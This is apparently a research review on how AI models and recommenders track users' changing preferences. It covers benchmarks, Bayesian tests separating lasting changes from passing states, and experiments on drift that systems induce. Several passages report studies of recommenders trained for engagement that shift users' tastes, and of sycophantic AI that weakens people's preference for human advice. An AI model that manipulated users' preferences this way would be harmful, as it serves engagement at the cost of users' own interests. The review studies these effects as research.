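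PersonaMem-Evo, part of the benchmark in *EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), tests models on preferences that change several times. For example, a user may enjoy strenuous hikes, give them up after an injury, then take up gentle walks. The test has 505 questions with four options each. Eight recent models, all using the same memory system, scored between 40.0 percent (GPT-5.5) and 51.5 percent (Kimi K2.6).

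The benchmark's main contribution is checking whether the memory contains the evidence needed to answer a question. For questions about how a preference developed, the memory held all the necessary evidence 92.2 percent of the time, but only 46.6 percent of the answers in the same analysis were correct. Poor storage therefore explains few of these errors. The check doesn't show whether the search found the evidence, so it can't distinguish retrieval failures from update failures.

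### What simulated users cannot show

Language models wrote the users' conversations in all four benchmarks. In HorizonBench, a language model also determined which preferences a fire or a promotion would change, and in which direction. A high score therefore shows that a model's answers match the generator's assumptions about people. Those assumptions may be stereotypes, since some real chief executives presumably still enjoy Socratic discussion.

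Simulated changes are also more clear-cut than real ones. In STALE, a single remark signals each change, and the researchers removed other conversations that might have affected the answer. Chao and colleagues acknowledge that real changes may be gradual, with no remark to signal them. For example, a user may slowly tire of long answers without any one event from which a model could infer it.

Uddin and colleagues argue that real users are harder to follow than simulated ones, so systems that fail in simulation are unlikely to succeed in practice. But real users also complain when a reply is wrong. If Mei Ling Chen got a story when she wanted a plan, she could say so, and the assistant would have the kind of explicit statement that helped both newer models. In HorizonBench, the history is complete before the model answers, so she can't react, and the model can't ask what she wants because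 it has to pick one of five replies.

These tests therefore can't show how often assistants act on outdated preferences in ordinary use, or how long such an error lasts before the user corrects it. To find out, researchers would have to follow real users for several months, periodically ask them what they want, and compare their replies with the assistant's answers.

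## Telling a lasting change from a passing state

Language models that miss changes in preference can also make the opposite error by treating a request for one task as a lasting preference. In a control condition of Cahyono's experiment, GLM-5.3 Flash recorded a preference for brevity in 45 percent of runs after a user asked for a two-line summary of a news article. *MemBubble* (2026), which collects stable preferences from real conversations, guards against this error by rejecting any preference tied to translating, rewriting or summarizing a particular text.

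When our user asks for a short answer, the assistant can give her one. The hard decision is whether to change the note that she prefers detail.

### Why the occasions must be separate

Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that her preference has changed for good, a 20 percent chance that she is in a passing state in which she wants short answers, and a 78 percent chance that nothing has changed. A request for brevity has a probability of 0.9 under either kind of change and 0.1 otherwise. These numbers are only illustrative. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each explanation by the probability of the request under it, then divides by the total:

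P(lasting change | one request) = (0.02 · 0.9) / (0.02 · 0.9 + 0.20 · 0.9 + 0.78 · 0.1) = 0.018 / 0.276 = 6.5%

The probability of a passing state is now 65 percent. How much a second request changes this probability depends on when she makes it. Later the same day, she is still in the same state, so the request again has a probability of 0.9 under both kinds of change. On a separate day, after any passing state has ended, the request has a probability of 0.9 if the change is lasting and 0.1 if it was passing.

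| Requests for brevity | Probability of a lasting change, all requests on one day | Probability of a lasting change, each request on a separate day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| 2 | 8.7% | 39% |
| 3 | 9.0% | 85% |
| 4 | 9.1% | 98% |

Repeated requests for less detail on one day make it very likely that something has changed. But a passing state stays ten times as probable as a lasting change, because each request has the same probability, 0.9, under both. So the probability of a lasting change can't rise above 1 in 11, however often the user asks that day. Each request on a separate day multiplies the odds of a lasting change over a passing state by nine. If the user returns to detailed answers on the second day, the probability of a lasting change falls to 0.8 percent.

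A change-point test can mistake the effect of a deadline for a new preference if it treats ten choices from one afternoon as ten independent pieces of evidence. The prior probability of a lasting change also matters. If it were 0.5 percent, seeing the new behavior on three separate occasions would raise the probability to only 58 percent.

### States that last for days or keep coming back

The calculation assumes that the passing state is over by the next occasion, but deadline pressure can last a week or more. If a state has an 80 percent chance of continuing from one day to the next, it lasts about five days on average. Requests on three consecutive days then raise the probability of a lasting change to only 13 percent. Three requests at weekly intervals raise it to 56 percent, and a fourth raises it to 86 percent. The occasions must be far enough apart for most passing states to have ended.

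A state that returns every workday is harder to tell from a lasting change. If half of the 20 percent probability given to passing states belongs to a pattern in which she wants short answers only on workdays, then after requests for brevity on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, the probability of a general lasting change is 16 percent instead of 85, and that of the workday pattern is 82 percent. More workday requests would hardly help separate the two explanations, since both predict them equally well. A request for brevity on Saturday would raise the probability of a general change to 64 percent, while a request for detail would lower it to 2 percent.

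If the workday pattern is right, the correct note is "prefers short answers on workdays", so the system needs to label preferences with the contexts where they apply. *HabitusMem* (2026) argues that a record of only what users say and do isn't enough to distinguish an instruction for one context from a standing preference, and proposes storing beliefs about the user instead.

Context labels have drawbacks. The system must recognize the context from the time, the task or something the user says, and dividing the feedback by context leaves less evidence for each one. Language models also tend to apply preferences too widely. *PairPref* (2026) tested eight models on pairs of situations with the same request and the same valid preference, where the preference should guide the answer in only one situation. The models kept applying it in the other, regardless of how much the memory contained, how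 it was presented or how they were prompted.

### A slow and a fast component

The split of behavior into trait, state and error suggests a user model with a slow component for the user's usual level of preference and a fast one for their temporary state. The level changes little from week to week, while the state shrinks towards zero within days. A Kalman filter can track both. When the user's behavior differs from the prediction, the filter divides the difference among level, state and noise in proportion to their variances.

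For example, a system estimates that a user's usual rating for long answers is 7 out of 10. The error in that estimate has a variance of 0.5, her passing state has a variance of 2, and the noise has a variance of 4. She now rates a long answer 3, four points lower than expected. The filter attributes 8 percent of the difference to her usual level, 31 percent to her state and the rest to noise. It lowers the estimate of her usual level to 6.7 and estimates her preference today at 5.5. If she gives no more ratings for a month, the effect of her state fades and the predicted rating rises to 6.7.

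The same model gives ratings more weight when they are spread over time. Ten ratings of 3 on one day lower the estimated level only to 6.3, because they all share one state. Ten ratings of 3 spaced far enough apart that each reflects a different state lower it to 5.2, even if the level itself doesn't drift.

A simpler approach compares a recent average with a long-run one. Sun, Zhang and Zeng (2025), in *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents*, do this for five features of a conversation: tone, emotion, length, density of information and formality. Their system, PAMU, uses a sliding window for the recent average and exponential weighting for the long-run one, then combines them:

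estimate = λ · recent average + (1 − λ) · long-run average

The constant λ sets how much weight the recent average gets in the estimate. PAMU turns the estimate into an instruction such as "Length: brief" and adds it to the prompt. When the two averages differ widely relative to their usual variation, PAMU registers a change and rewrites the instruction.

Sun and colleagues added PAMU to four memory systems and tested them on questions about long conversations. With a LLaMA model of 7 billion weights, the best system's score on questions about time rose from 17.6 to 23.2 out of 100. The gains were much smaller on questions that needed only one session. The same memory system, with a small Qwen model, rose from 17.2 to 17.9 on those. The scores measure how well answers match reference answers about what was said, not whether PAMU estimated anyone's preferences correctly.

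The researchers tested fixed preferences by replacing the changing estimates with averages from the first five turns. For three of the four memory systems, this version still achieved more than half of PAMU's gain on questions about time, which also casts doubt on how much the tracking contributed. In the best system, removing either the recent or the long-run average lowered the score below its level without PAMU.

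The paper's example of a preference change is really a passing state. A user who has enjoyed short jokes says, "Actually, I have a serious task now", and asks for more detail. PAMU detects the change at once, and ten annotators rated its next answer 4.5 out of 5 for fit, compared with 2.2 without PAMU. The new style was right for that task, but nothing she said suggests she'll want it next week. PAMU combines its two averages into a single estimate, so it doesn't keep separate predictions for today and next week.

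PAMU also measures length from the assistant's own replies. If the assistant writes long answers for any reason, PAMU's estimate moves towards a preference for long answers, even if the user dislikes them.

### Revising, limiting or waiting

A system that keeps written notes about a user must choose how to handle each new piece of evidence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs*, propose three options: commit the evidence to the user model, defer a decision, or ignore it. Their system, CORE, decides separately whether to reply or to ask the user for clarification.

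They also argue against updating after every remark. If each remark shifts the logarithm of the odds between two preferences, the effects of occasional misleading remarks add up. Suppose the odds are 100 to 1 that a user prefers detail, and one turn in ten contains a request for brevity that applies only to the current task. If the system counts each such request as nine-to-one evidence of a lasting preference for brevity, and the other turns contain no evidence about length, the odds will be about even after 21 turns, although the user's preference has not changed.

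Deferring prevents this, but CORE doesn't keep a lasting record of the evidence it defers. It can reconsider a remark that is still in the conversation, but it has no separate store where remarks from different weeks can accumulate.

Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, provide such a store. Their system also defends against false preferences that attackers plant in documents. From each statement, a small language model extracts the preference, where it applies and whether it sounds permanent. About seven in ten events contain no preference, so the model must also learn to extract nothing. A second network then chooses one of six actions:

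- keep the existing note
- add a new note
- limit the existing note to a context
- revise the note
- hold the claim in quarantine
- ask the user

CAPTURE stores its notes in three layers. Confidence in a note halves in about 69 days for stable preferences (a decay rate of 0.01 per day), 7 days for preferences tied to a context (0.1), and 1.4 days for temporary goals (0.5). The developers chose these rates by trying different values on validation data. When the system learned the rates instead, all three moved towards 0.08, and it followed fewer genuine changes.

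A claim in quarantine can't affect answers, and CAPTURE deletes it after 14 days unless a similar statement confirms it. Evidence from separate occasions can therefore accumulate, but only if the user returns to the subject often enough. If someone mentions the length of answers once a month, each quarantined claim will expire before the next one arrives.

CAPTURE overwrites a stable preference only after two statements in separate sessions, or three in the same session, each with a confidence of at least 0.8. In the running example, the probability of a lasting change is only 39 percent after requests on two occasions, and 9 percent after three requests on one day. The single-session rule is therefore hard to justify unless the user's words indicate permanence. A single "from now on" is stronger evidence of a lasting change than a thousand requests for "a short answer, please" on one day.

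Hossain and colleagues tested the system on 480 simulated conversation histories from 96 simulated users. The table shows how often each method's answers followed genuine changes, and how often the method wrongly stored sarcasm, typos or weak hints as preferences:

| Method | Followed genuine changes | Stored false changes |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieves recent statements | 85.7% | 41.2% |
| Replaces any note that a new statement contradicts | 81.5% | 24.1% |
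| Standard neural network with the same training labels | 82.1% | 12.4% |
| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 8.9% |

CAPTURE made far fewer false changes than the simple methods while following about as many genuine ones. A standard network trained on the same labels did nearly as well, so most of this advantage came from the labels. With all notes in one layer, the share of genuine changes CAPTURE followed fell by 5.4 percentage points.

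The layers and context labels helped most when an old preference was still partly valid. The researchers measured regret, which is how far a reply's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell below that of the best available reply. After sudden changes, CAPTURE and retrieval of recent statements both had a regret of 0.26. When preferences switched with context, CAPTURE's regret was 0.28 and retrieval's was 0.35. When old preferences returned, the figures were 0.31 and 0.39. At switches between contexts, CAPTURE correctly limited the note to a context 71 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the method that replaces contradicted notes.

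People don't always agree on the right action either. Three annotators labeled 720 events, and their agreement on the six actions was moderate, at 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Their final labels matched the simulation's 83.6 percent of the time.

In a user study, 40 people had four to six sessions with an assistant over two to three weeks. At the end of each session, they judged whether each preference the system had extracted was genuine, temporary, specific to a context, or wrong. The researchers then ran the recorded conversations through each method. CAPTURE's answers beat an unpersonalized model's in 67.5 percent of comparisons, compared with 63.0 percent for the method that replaces contradicted notes.

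This is evidence that CAPTURE's advantage isn't limited to simulated users. But participants had to label a preference as temporary or genuine before they could know whether it would last, and the study was too short to check their predictions over months.

### Thresholds from a month of clicks

Recommenders receive much more feedback than assistants, so they can require more evidence before treating an interest as lasting. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark of 200 users from more than a million social media interactions over 30 days. It distinguishes long-term preferences from short-term intents, such as an interest in cruises while planning a holiday.

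An explicit signal that supports a preference, such as a like or a save, counts for one point, and an implicit one, such as watching most of a video, counts for half a point. A long-term preference needs 20 points if the evidence is explicit and 50 points (100 signals) if it is implicit. A short-term intent needs only 3 points because it has less time to build up evidence. Jiang and colleagues chose these thresholds by experiment for this dataset.

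The score counts events, but by the argument from Bayes' rule, it should count separate occasions. As described, the threshold would treat 20 likes from one evening of holiday planning the same as 20 likes over a month. Requiring evidence from several different weeks would better test whether an interest lasts.

The researchers also followed 1,554 sustained patterns of interest, each covering one user and one category of content. They classed 77 percent as reinforced (the user kept returning to the category), 13 percent as diminishing, 8 percent as emerging, and about 1 percent as short bursts. Most interests that last long enough to measure therefore seem fairly steady within a month. The analysis covered only sustained patterns, so the 1 percent figure doesn't measure how common passing interests are.

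Thirty days is too short to show what happened to the 13 percent. An interest that fades in the third week may be gone for good, or it may return next month. A feed that stops showing a topic will also reduce engagement with it, even if the user's interest hasn't changed.

Another problem is that the 200 users are artificial. To protect privacy, each one in the source dataset was created by sampling from the pooled histories of about ten real people with similar interests. If one of the ten loses interest in cooking, the pool's engagement with cooking may fall by only about a tenth. Pooling can therefore make preferences look steadier than they are, so the 77 percent shouldn't be taken as the share of one person's interests that remain stable.

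The benchmark also tests whether models stop using a short-term preference after it expires. GPT-5.5 relied on the outdated preference in 25.7 percent of cases when it had a written profile of the user. With Mem0, which retrieves individual facts, it did so in 51.4 percent. In one kind of failure, an assistant kept tailoring its answers to cruise planning after that interest had expired. A short-term preference therefore needs an end date or a rule for when to stop using it.

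### When to ask the user

An assistant can also ask the user, "Should I keep answers short from now on, only at work, or just for today?" The answer may settle in one turn what would otherwise take weeks of observation. But the question takes up the user's time, and they may answer it wrongly.

Hossain and colleagues derive a rule for this trade-off. Let p be the probability of a lasting change, and let both possible errors cost 1: saving a new preference that doesn't last, and missing one that does. Without asking, the best decision has an expected cost equal to the smaller of p and 1 − p. Asking costs κ for the interruption plus ε for the chance of a wrong answer, so the assistant should ask when

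min(p, 1 − p) > κ + ε

They developed the rule to distinguish genuine statements from planted ones, but it works the same way here. In their simulation, delaying an answer by one turn cost 0.094, and 8 percent of the simulated users' replies were wrong, for a total of 0.174. The researchers warn that 0.094 may not be on the same scale as the cost of an error, so the results for the running example are only illustrative:

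| Separate occasions | Cost of keeping the old note | Cost of saving the new one | Cost of asking | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.17 | Keep the old note |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.17 | Ask |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.17 | Save the new note |

The two errors are rarely equally harmful. If the assistant misses a real change, the user has to ask for a short answer again. If it wrongly saves a preference for brevity, it may leave out a safety warning without her noticing. Suppose a missed change counts as a loss of 1 and a wrong note as a loss of 3. After three occasions, the assistant is 85 percent sure the change is real, so saving the note without asking has an expected loss of 0.45. Asking has an expected loss of about 0.20, including the risk of a wrong reply, so the assistant should still ask.

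Real users may be less reliable than the simulated ones because of projection bias. If a quarter of their replies were wrong and both errors again had a loss of 1, asking would be worthwhile only when p was between 34 and 66 percent. Waiting to ask can help, because "Do you still want short answers?" is easier to answer after the deadline than "Will you always want short answers?" is during it.

Tests suggest that asking the user helps a little. CAPTURE asks when it is unsure which of the six actions to take, up to a limit of about one question in twelve interactions. In the simulation, 79 percent of its questions were warranted, and it asked in 70 percent of the cases where it should have. Without questions, the share of genuine changes it followed was 3.6 percentage points lower. When the method that replaces contradicted notes was allowed to ask about as often, its share rose by only 0.9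 points, from 81.5 to 82.4 percent. Only 56 percent of its questions were warranted, so the choice of when to ask probably matters.

The study with 40 participants can't show how real users react to such questions. Whenever CAPTURE would have asked one, the researchers supplied the label the participant had already given, so nobody was interrupted and every reply matched the label.

Asking also fails when the assistant is confident but wrong. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that ask before acting if their memory contains no relevant preference. If the memory says that a user likes Coke, the agent brings her a Coke without asking, even if she has switched to Sprite. The researchers prove that, under their assumptions, an agent that never learns from corrections after acting can keep making such errors in a fixed share of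 tasks, while one that updates its memory after the first error makes at most one error per change in preference. In simulated household and shopping tasks, agents that could both ask beforehand and learn from corrections did better than agents that could do only one.

The limit of one error per change assumes that a correction reveals the user's current preference, but a correction can reflect a passing state. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a sleepy user rejects a Coke and says, "I prefer tea when I am sleepy." The agent can learn from this when the preference applies. If she had said only "Tea, please", an agent that updated its memory after every correction might bring her tea the next morning, when she was awake and wanted a Coke.

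## Separating the drift a system causes from the drift that would happen anyway

If a user asks for short answers on many separate occasions, her preference has probably changed for good. But the assistant may have caused the change, and her requests look the same either way. To work out how much of the drift the assistant caused, we need to know what she would have wanted if it had behaved differently.

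### How a system changes what it measures

A system can change a user's taste, because people often come to like what they see regularly. It can also change the record of her taste without changing the taste itself, because she can't choose what the system never offers.

Some training methods reward a system for changing its users. A recommender that maximizes engagement over months scores higher if people come to want things that are easy to supply. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why some preferences bring more engagement than others. There may be more content that satisfies them, and people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones. A system that maximizes only immediate engagement lacks this incentive, but it can still shift preferences as a side effect.

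*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) shows how easy recommending becomes when tastes follow recommendations. In its mathematical model, people move towards content they already lean towards and away from content they dislike. The recommender only has to find out which half of the range of content a user leans towards, then keep recommending any item from that half. The user's taste moves towards the item, so total regret stays below a fixed limit however long this continues. The recommender can therefore do almost perfectly by this measure with very little information about what the user liked at the start.

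### When only the record changes

*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) studies the case in which users' preferences stay the same. In its example, one person likes drama and horror films, and another likes drama and science fiction. By chance, the system first recommends a drama to both. Both rate it highly, so the system recommends more dramas, gets more high ratings, and infers that the two have the same taste. In the logs, both people's viewing narrows to drama, although their tastes haven't changed.

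In their causal diagram, recommendations affect which ratings the system collects, the ratings determine its estimate of the user's preferences, and the estimate determines the next recommendations. The user's true preferences affect every rating, but nothing in the diagram affects those preferences.

To break the loop, the system has to estimate how she would rate an item if the recommendation didn't depend on her past ratings. In causal inference, such a recommendation is an intervention, and the resulting distribution of ratings is written P(rating | do(recommend the item)). The researchers' method, CAFL, estimates this by weighting each rating based on one over the probability that the system would recommend that item at that time. If the system recommends dramas 90 percent of the time and science fiction 10 percent, 100 recommendations produce about 90 drama ratings with a basic weight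 of 1.11 each and 10 science fiction ratings with a weight of 10 each. Both genres then have a total weight of about 100, as if the system had recommended them equally often.

The basic method requires every item to have some chance of being recommended each time, because weighting can't make up for ratings that don't exist. Many recommenders break this condition by never recommending the same film to the same person twice. CAFL replaces the missing ratings with ratings from other times, assuming that the user would respond to the film the same way at any time.

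In a simulation with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, the correction lowered the mean squared error of the predicted ratings from 2.00 to 1.82. The best earlier correction reached 1.90.

CAFL can't detect induced drift because its diagram has no arrow from recommendations to preferences. Krauth and colleagues suggest a version in which preferences depend on the date, but they still wouldn't depend on what the system had shown. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023) designed a recommender for changing preferences that attributes the changes to unobserved outside factors, such as a pregnancy. They acknowledge that past interactions may also influence preferences, but they leave this link out because it is hard to infer from the data and they expect it to be weak. If their recommender did change someone's taste, the model would wrongly attribute the change to an outside factor.

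### Why one system's logs are not enough

Suppose our user's preference for detail falls by 0.1 a week while the assistant gives her only short replies. A simple model of the change is

weekly change in preference = n + c·s

where n is the natural drift, s is the share of replies that are short, and c is the effect of short replies. Because s is always 1, the logs reveal only that n + c = −0.1. Her life may account for the whole change (n = −0.1, c = 0), or the assistant may (n = 0, c = −0.1). She may even have been developing a taste for detail that the assistant more than cancelled out (n = 0.1, c = −0.2). More logs of the same kind would make the sum more precise but wouldn't separate its parts.

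An assistant that varies its replies according to what users seem to want will give some users short replies because they have already started to prefer them. Short replies and a declining preference for detail will then be correlated in the logs even if the replies have no effect on preferences. A single system's logs can separate the drift it causes from the drift that would happen anyway only if the system makes some of its choices at random and those choices vary enough to affect preferences.

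The provider could randomly assign users to get either short or detailed replies for two months. If the preference for detail falls by an average of 0.9 in the short-reply group and 0.3 in the detailed-reply group, the difference of 0.6 is the effect of short replies compared with detailed ones, apart from chance variation.

The fall of 0.3 may not be natural drift, because detailed replies may influence people too. An experiment measures the difference between two ways of treating users, and someone has to choose which is the baseline. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines induced change as the distance between a person's expected preferences under a given policy and under a reference policy. It adds that the appropriate reference depends on the person's culture and stage of development.

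Both groups must also face the same choice at the end. If the assistant kept offering one group mostly short answers, that group's choices would reflect the options available. When preferences can't be observed directly, *Constructive Alignment* suggests comparing what people choose in a fixed decision context.

Giving a user a detailed answer at random once a week shows whether she likes detail now, so the provider can correct its record of her preferences. But to learn how months of short replies have changed her taste, the provider needs a similar group of users who were assigned to go without short replies over the same months.

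Such experiments are expensive and may annoy users, so researchers also look for unplanned events that resemble them. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, used sudden jumps in direct visits to product pages on Amazon. If direct traffic to the products recommended on a page stayed steady during a jump, they could attribute extra clicks on those products to the recommendations. They found over 4,000 products with such jumps in nine months of browsing by 2.1 million users. The method measures how many clicks recommendations cause, but not whether they change anyone's taste. A provider that shortened replies in one country first could compare preferences there with those in another country, if preferences in both countries would otherwise have changed in parallel.

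### Simulating a different recommender

Carroll and colleagues try to estimate induced drift before anyone uses a new recommender, using logs from earlier ones. In their model, the user has a hidden internal state z_t at each step. It includes her preferences u_t and anything else that affects her future behavior, such as what she expects the feed to show. The recommender shows a selection of items, called a slate, s_t, and she picks one item, x_t. Her next state depends on her present state and on the slate:

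P(z_(t+1) | z_t, s_t)

This is the arrow that CAFL leaves out.

The logs contain slates and choices but no preferences, so the method has to assume how preferences produce choices:

P(user picks x) ∝ (share of x in the slate) · exp(β · u_t·x)

The product u_t·x is the item's value to her, and β measures how consistently she picks what she values most. With two equally common items, this is the Bradley-Terry model with the difference in value multiplied by β.

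A neural network reads the slates and choices so far and outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. The choice model converts this into a prediction of what she will pick, and training improves the prediction. The developers don't have to specify how exposure changes taste, because the network learns this from the choices. To simulate a new recommender, the method repeats four steps:

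1. Estimate the user's preferences from her history.
2. Let the new recommender choose a slate.
3. Draw a simulated choice from the predicted probabilities.
4. Add the slate and the choice to her history.

The average of many such runs is the expected path of her preferences. But the old recommender may already have changed them. In such cases, another network estimates her initial preferences from her later choices, and the simulation starts from that estimate.

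Ideally, natural drift would be how a user's preferences would change if they could see and consider all the available content. Nobody can collect such data, so Carroll and colleagues use a recommender that picks at random. It favours no item but still influences the user, since a random selection from a catalogue of mostly action films is mostly action films. A random baseline is also hard to define for an assistant, because a user could get used to replies of random length too.

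The distance between induced and natural drift is the sum, over all steps, of

x_t·u_t − x_t·u_t^natural

Each step adds to the distance by how much more the user values the item she picked than she would have with her natural preferences. In the paper's simulation, preferences and items are directions on a circle, and an item's value is the cosine of the angle between them. If the recommender has moved a user's preferences to 270 degrees and she picks an item there, its value to her is 1. With natural preferences at 80 degrees, its value would be −0.98, so this step adds 1.98 to the distance.

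The measure can miss large changes. If the recommender moves a user's preferences from 80 to 180 degrees and she picks an item at 130, halfway between them, she values it equally with either set of preferences, so the distance is zero.

To penalize drift that the recommender causes, its training score adds up the value of each item the user picks under her current, initial and natural preferences. Her natural preferences are those she would have developed without the recommender. The recommender then gains less from creating a taste and satisfying it. Initial preferences alone would be a poor standard because using them would also penalize natural changes. The algorithm in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* aims to preserve initial preferences. Given those preferences and sufficiently varied content, it chooses a mix that leaves the user's taste almost unchanged.

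### What the simulation found

The simulated users' preferences were represented as angles on a circle and started near 130 degrees. Users chose more consistently when their preferences were near 80 or, especially, 270 degrees, which made them more valuable to a recommender. With random recommendations, their preferences tended to drift towards 80 degrees. A recommender trained for long-term engagement drove them to the other side of the circle.

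The table shows the total value of the items users picked, judged by three sets of preferences. Here the researchers used the true rules of the simulation instead of the network's estimates:

| Recommender's goal | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

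Training for long-term engagement produced 31 percent more engagement than training for immediate engagement, but the items had almost no value under the users' initial preferences. The penalty reversed this but reduced engagement by 30 percent. The last two columns improved partly because the penalized recommender was trained to raise those numbers. The improvement shows that the penalty works as designed, but not whether users would be better off.

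Using estimates instead of the true rules, the method still ranked the penalized recommender above the unpenalized one, but it overrated the unpenalized one. When the researchers trained the unpenalized recommender on simulated users from the network, the estimated sum of its three scores was 7.17, while the true sum was 3.36. The estimated score for natural preferences even had the wrong sign, at 1.48 compared with a true value of −1.83.

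The training data also made the task easier. In the 10,000 simulated histories, the recommender either showed all kinds of content evenly or picked a slate at random from a fixed set, so the logs contained the randomized exposure that a normal recommender's logs lack. Carroll and colleagues hope that logs from many different recommenders would provide enough variety in practice, but variety helps less if every recommender bases its choices on what users already like.

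### If the choice model is wrong

When given somewhat incorrect values of β, the method still produced preference estimates close to the best possible ones, but larger errors in β made the estimates worse. A wrong choice model usually predicted choices less accurately, so developers could compare several choice models and keep the one that predicts best.

This check fails when two explanations predict the same choices. Suppose a user goes from picking the short answer 69 percent of the time to 88 percent. If β, the consistency of her choices, stays at 1, her preference for short answers has grown from 0.8 to 2. If β has risen from 1 to 2.5, her preference is still 0.8 and she has only become more consistent. A system that made its users more habitual would then appear to have strengthened their preferences, and testing predictions on these choices could not reveal the mistake.

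A similar error occurs when the choice model omits something that influences choice. For example, if people tend to pick whatever is at the top of the list and the model ignores position, the method will count a change in the list's order as a change in taste. Carroll and colleagues note that developers could avoid the choice model by predicting only behavior, but developers would then have no estimate of preferences.

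### Experiments with people

Randomized experiments with people don't need a model of how exposure changes taste. In the five-minute conversations that Shi and colleagues studied, participants were randomly assigned an AI or a human partner, regardless of which they had asked for. In the AI group, 70.1 percent chose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 percent in the human group. Because the assignment was random, this difference is an effect of the partner.

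However, most of the gap seems to come from the human conversations. Before talking to anyone, about 68 percent of the AI group and 62 percent of the human group preferred an AI. Afterwards, that share rose by about two points in the AI group and fell by about 17 in the human group. The comparison is rough because the question changed slightly and no group went without a conversation. After talking to a human, people rated human listeners 1.23 points less judgmental on a seven-point scale, so they may have learned that talking to a human was better than they had feared.

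The 28-day trial used ChatGPT and assigned topics at random. Participants said at the start and the end whom they would choose for talking about personal issues, and could name both an AI and a human:

| Assigned topics | Chose an AI, before → after | Chose a human, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

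After adjustment for initial preferences, personal topics raised the odds of choosing an AI by a factor of 3.03 compared with impersonal topics (95 percent confidence interval 2.09 to 4.38), and open-ended conversations raised them by a factor of 2.25 (1.55 to 3.25). Personal topics also lowered the odds of choosing a human, to 0.56 times the odds with impersonal topics (0.38 to 0.83). Everyone used the AI, so these figures measure the effect of the topic, not the effect of using an AI.

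The groups already differed at the start, when 31.6 percent of the personal group and 20.2 percent of the impersonal group chose an AI. If the groups were about the same size, chance would rarely produce such a gap. The analysis included only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, and those who disliked discussing personal matters with an AI may have been more likely to leave the personal group. Adjusting for initial preferences can't fully correct for that, so the true effects may be smaller.

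How the AI responds matters as well as the topic. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some discussed personal matters with a sycophantic AI, which affirmed their views, and others with a neutral one. People generally preferred to ask those close to them for advice rather than the AI, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group (0.19 standard deviations). That group was also less satisfied with their social lives (0.20 standard deviations), though they spent no less time with other people. The AI kept no memory of earlier conversations, so these effects didn't depend on personalization.

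In a separate experiment, 54.6 percent of 500 people chose the sycophantic AI after trying it alongside a neutral one and one that challenged them. A provider that gave people the style they chose would therefore often give them the one that shifted their preferences towards AI.

First impressions can also be a poor guide to what people will like later. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) adjusted the internal activity of a language model to make it seek or avoid a personal relationship with the user. In a trial with 2,028 British adults, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale at first, but only 4 points more by the twentieth session. Over time, they found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging and the relationship-avoiding versions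 more so. A recommender trained only on these ratings might treat the shift as a change in its users, when repeated exposure had changed how they responded to the same behavior.

### Personalization and repeated use

A personalized assistant could change a user because it has information about her or simply because she talks to it every day. The five-day study *Tailored to you* separates these effects by comparing three versions of an AI that gave relationship advice. One had no personal information, one had summaries of earlier conversations, and one had a profile from a survey.

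Participants felt closer to the AI by an average of 0.15 points per session, and neither kind of personalization detectably changed this rate. They also found the AI more useful and competent over time, at about the same rate in all three groups. Kirk and colleagues likewise found that access to past conversations made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the AI.

The evidence that repeated use had an effect is weaker than it looks, because the study randomized only which version of the AI people used, and everyone talked to it on all five days. The rise could partly reflect the changing daily topics or growing familiarity with the questionnaires. A comparison group that answered the same questions without using the AI would help separate these explanations.

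Personalization did affect some outcomes. People's rate of disclosing personal information grew faster with memory, although they didn't report more intimate conversations. Comfort with asking friends and experts for advice fell in the memory group and the group without personalization, but not in the group with survey profiles. The difference between the survey-profile group and the group without personalization was clear for experts and borderline for friends, so survey profiles may have reduced the drift away from human advice.

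After the first session, people in both personalized groups were less willing to follow the AI's advice. But the memory version had no memories yet and differed from the unpersonalized version only in its instructions, so at least in that group, what the AI knew about people can't have caused the difference.

### Lasting changes and immediate responses

The experiments differ in how long after the first conversation the researchers measured preferences:

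| Experiment | What differed between groups | Last measurement of preferences | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute conversations | AI or human partner | Minutes after the conversation | An immediate response |
| *Tailored to you* | Form of personalization | After the fifth daily session | A difference after several days of use |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic or neutral AI | End of three weeks | A shift that lasted while use continued |
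| 28-day trial | Topic of conversation | Day 28 | A shift present after a month of use |

The three-week study has the best evidence of persistence, because the shift appeared early and was still there in the third week. The 28-day trial found larger changes but measured them only once after the start. Participants in both studies used the AI until the end, so the results don't show whether their preferences would have returned to normal without it. They also reported whom they would turn to, which may differ from whom they actually turn to.

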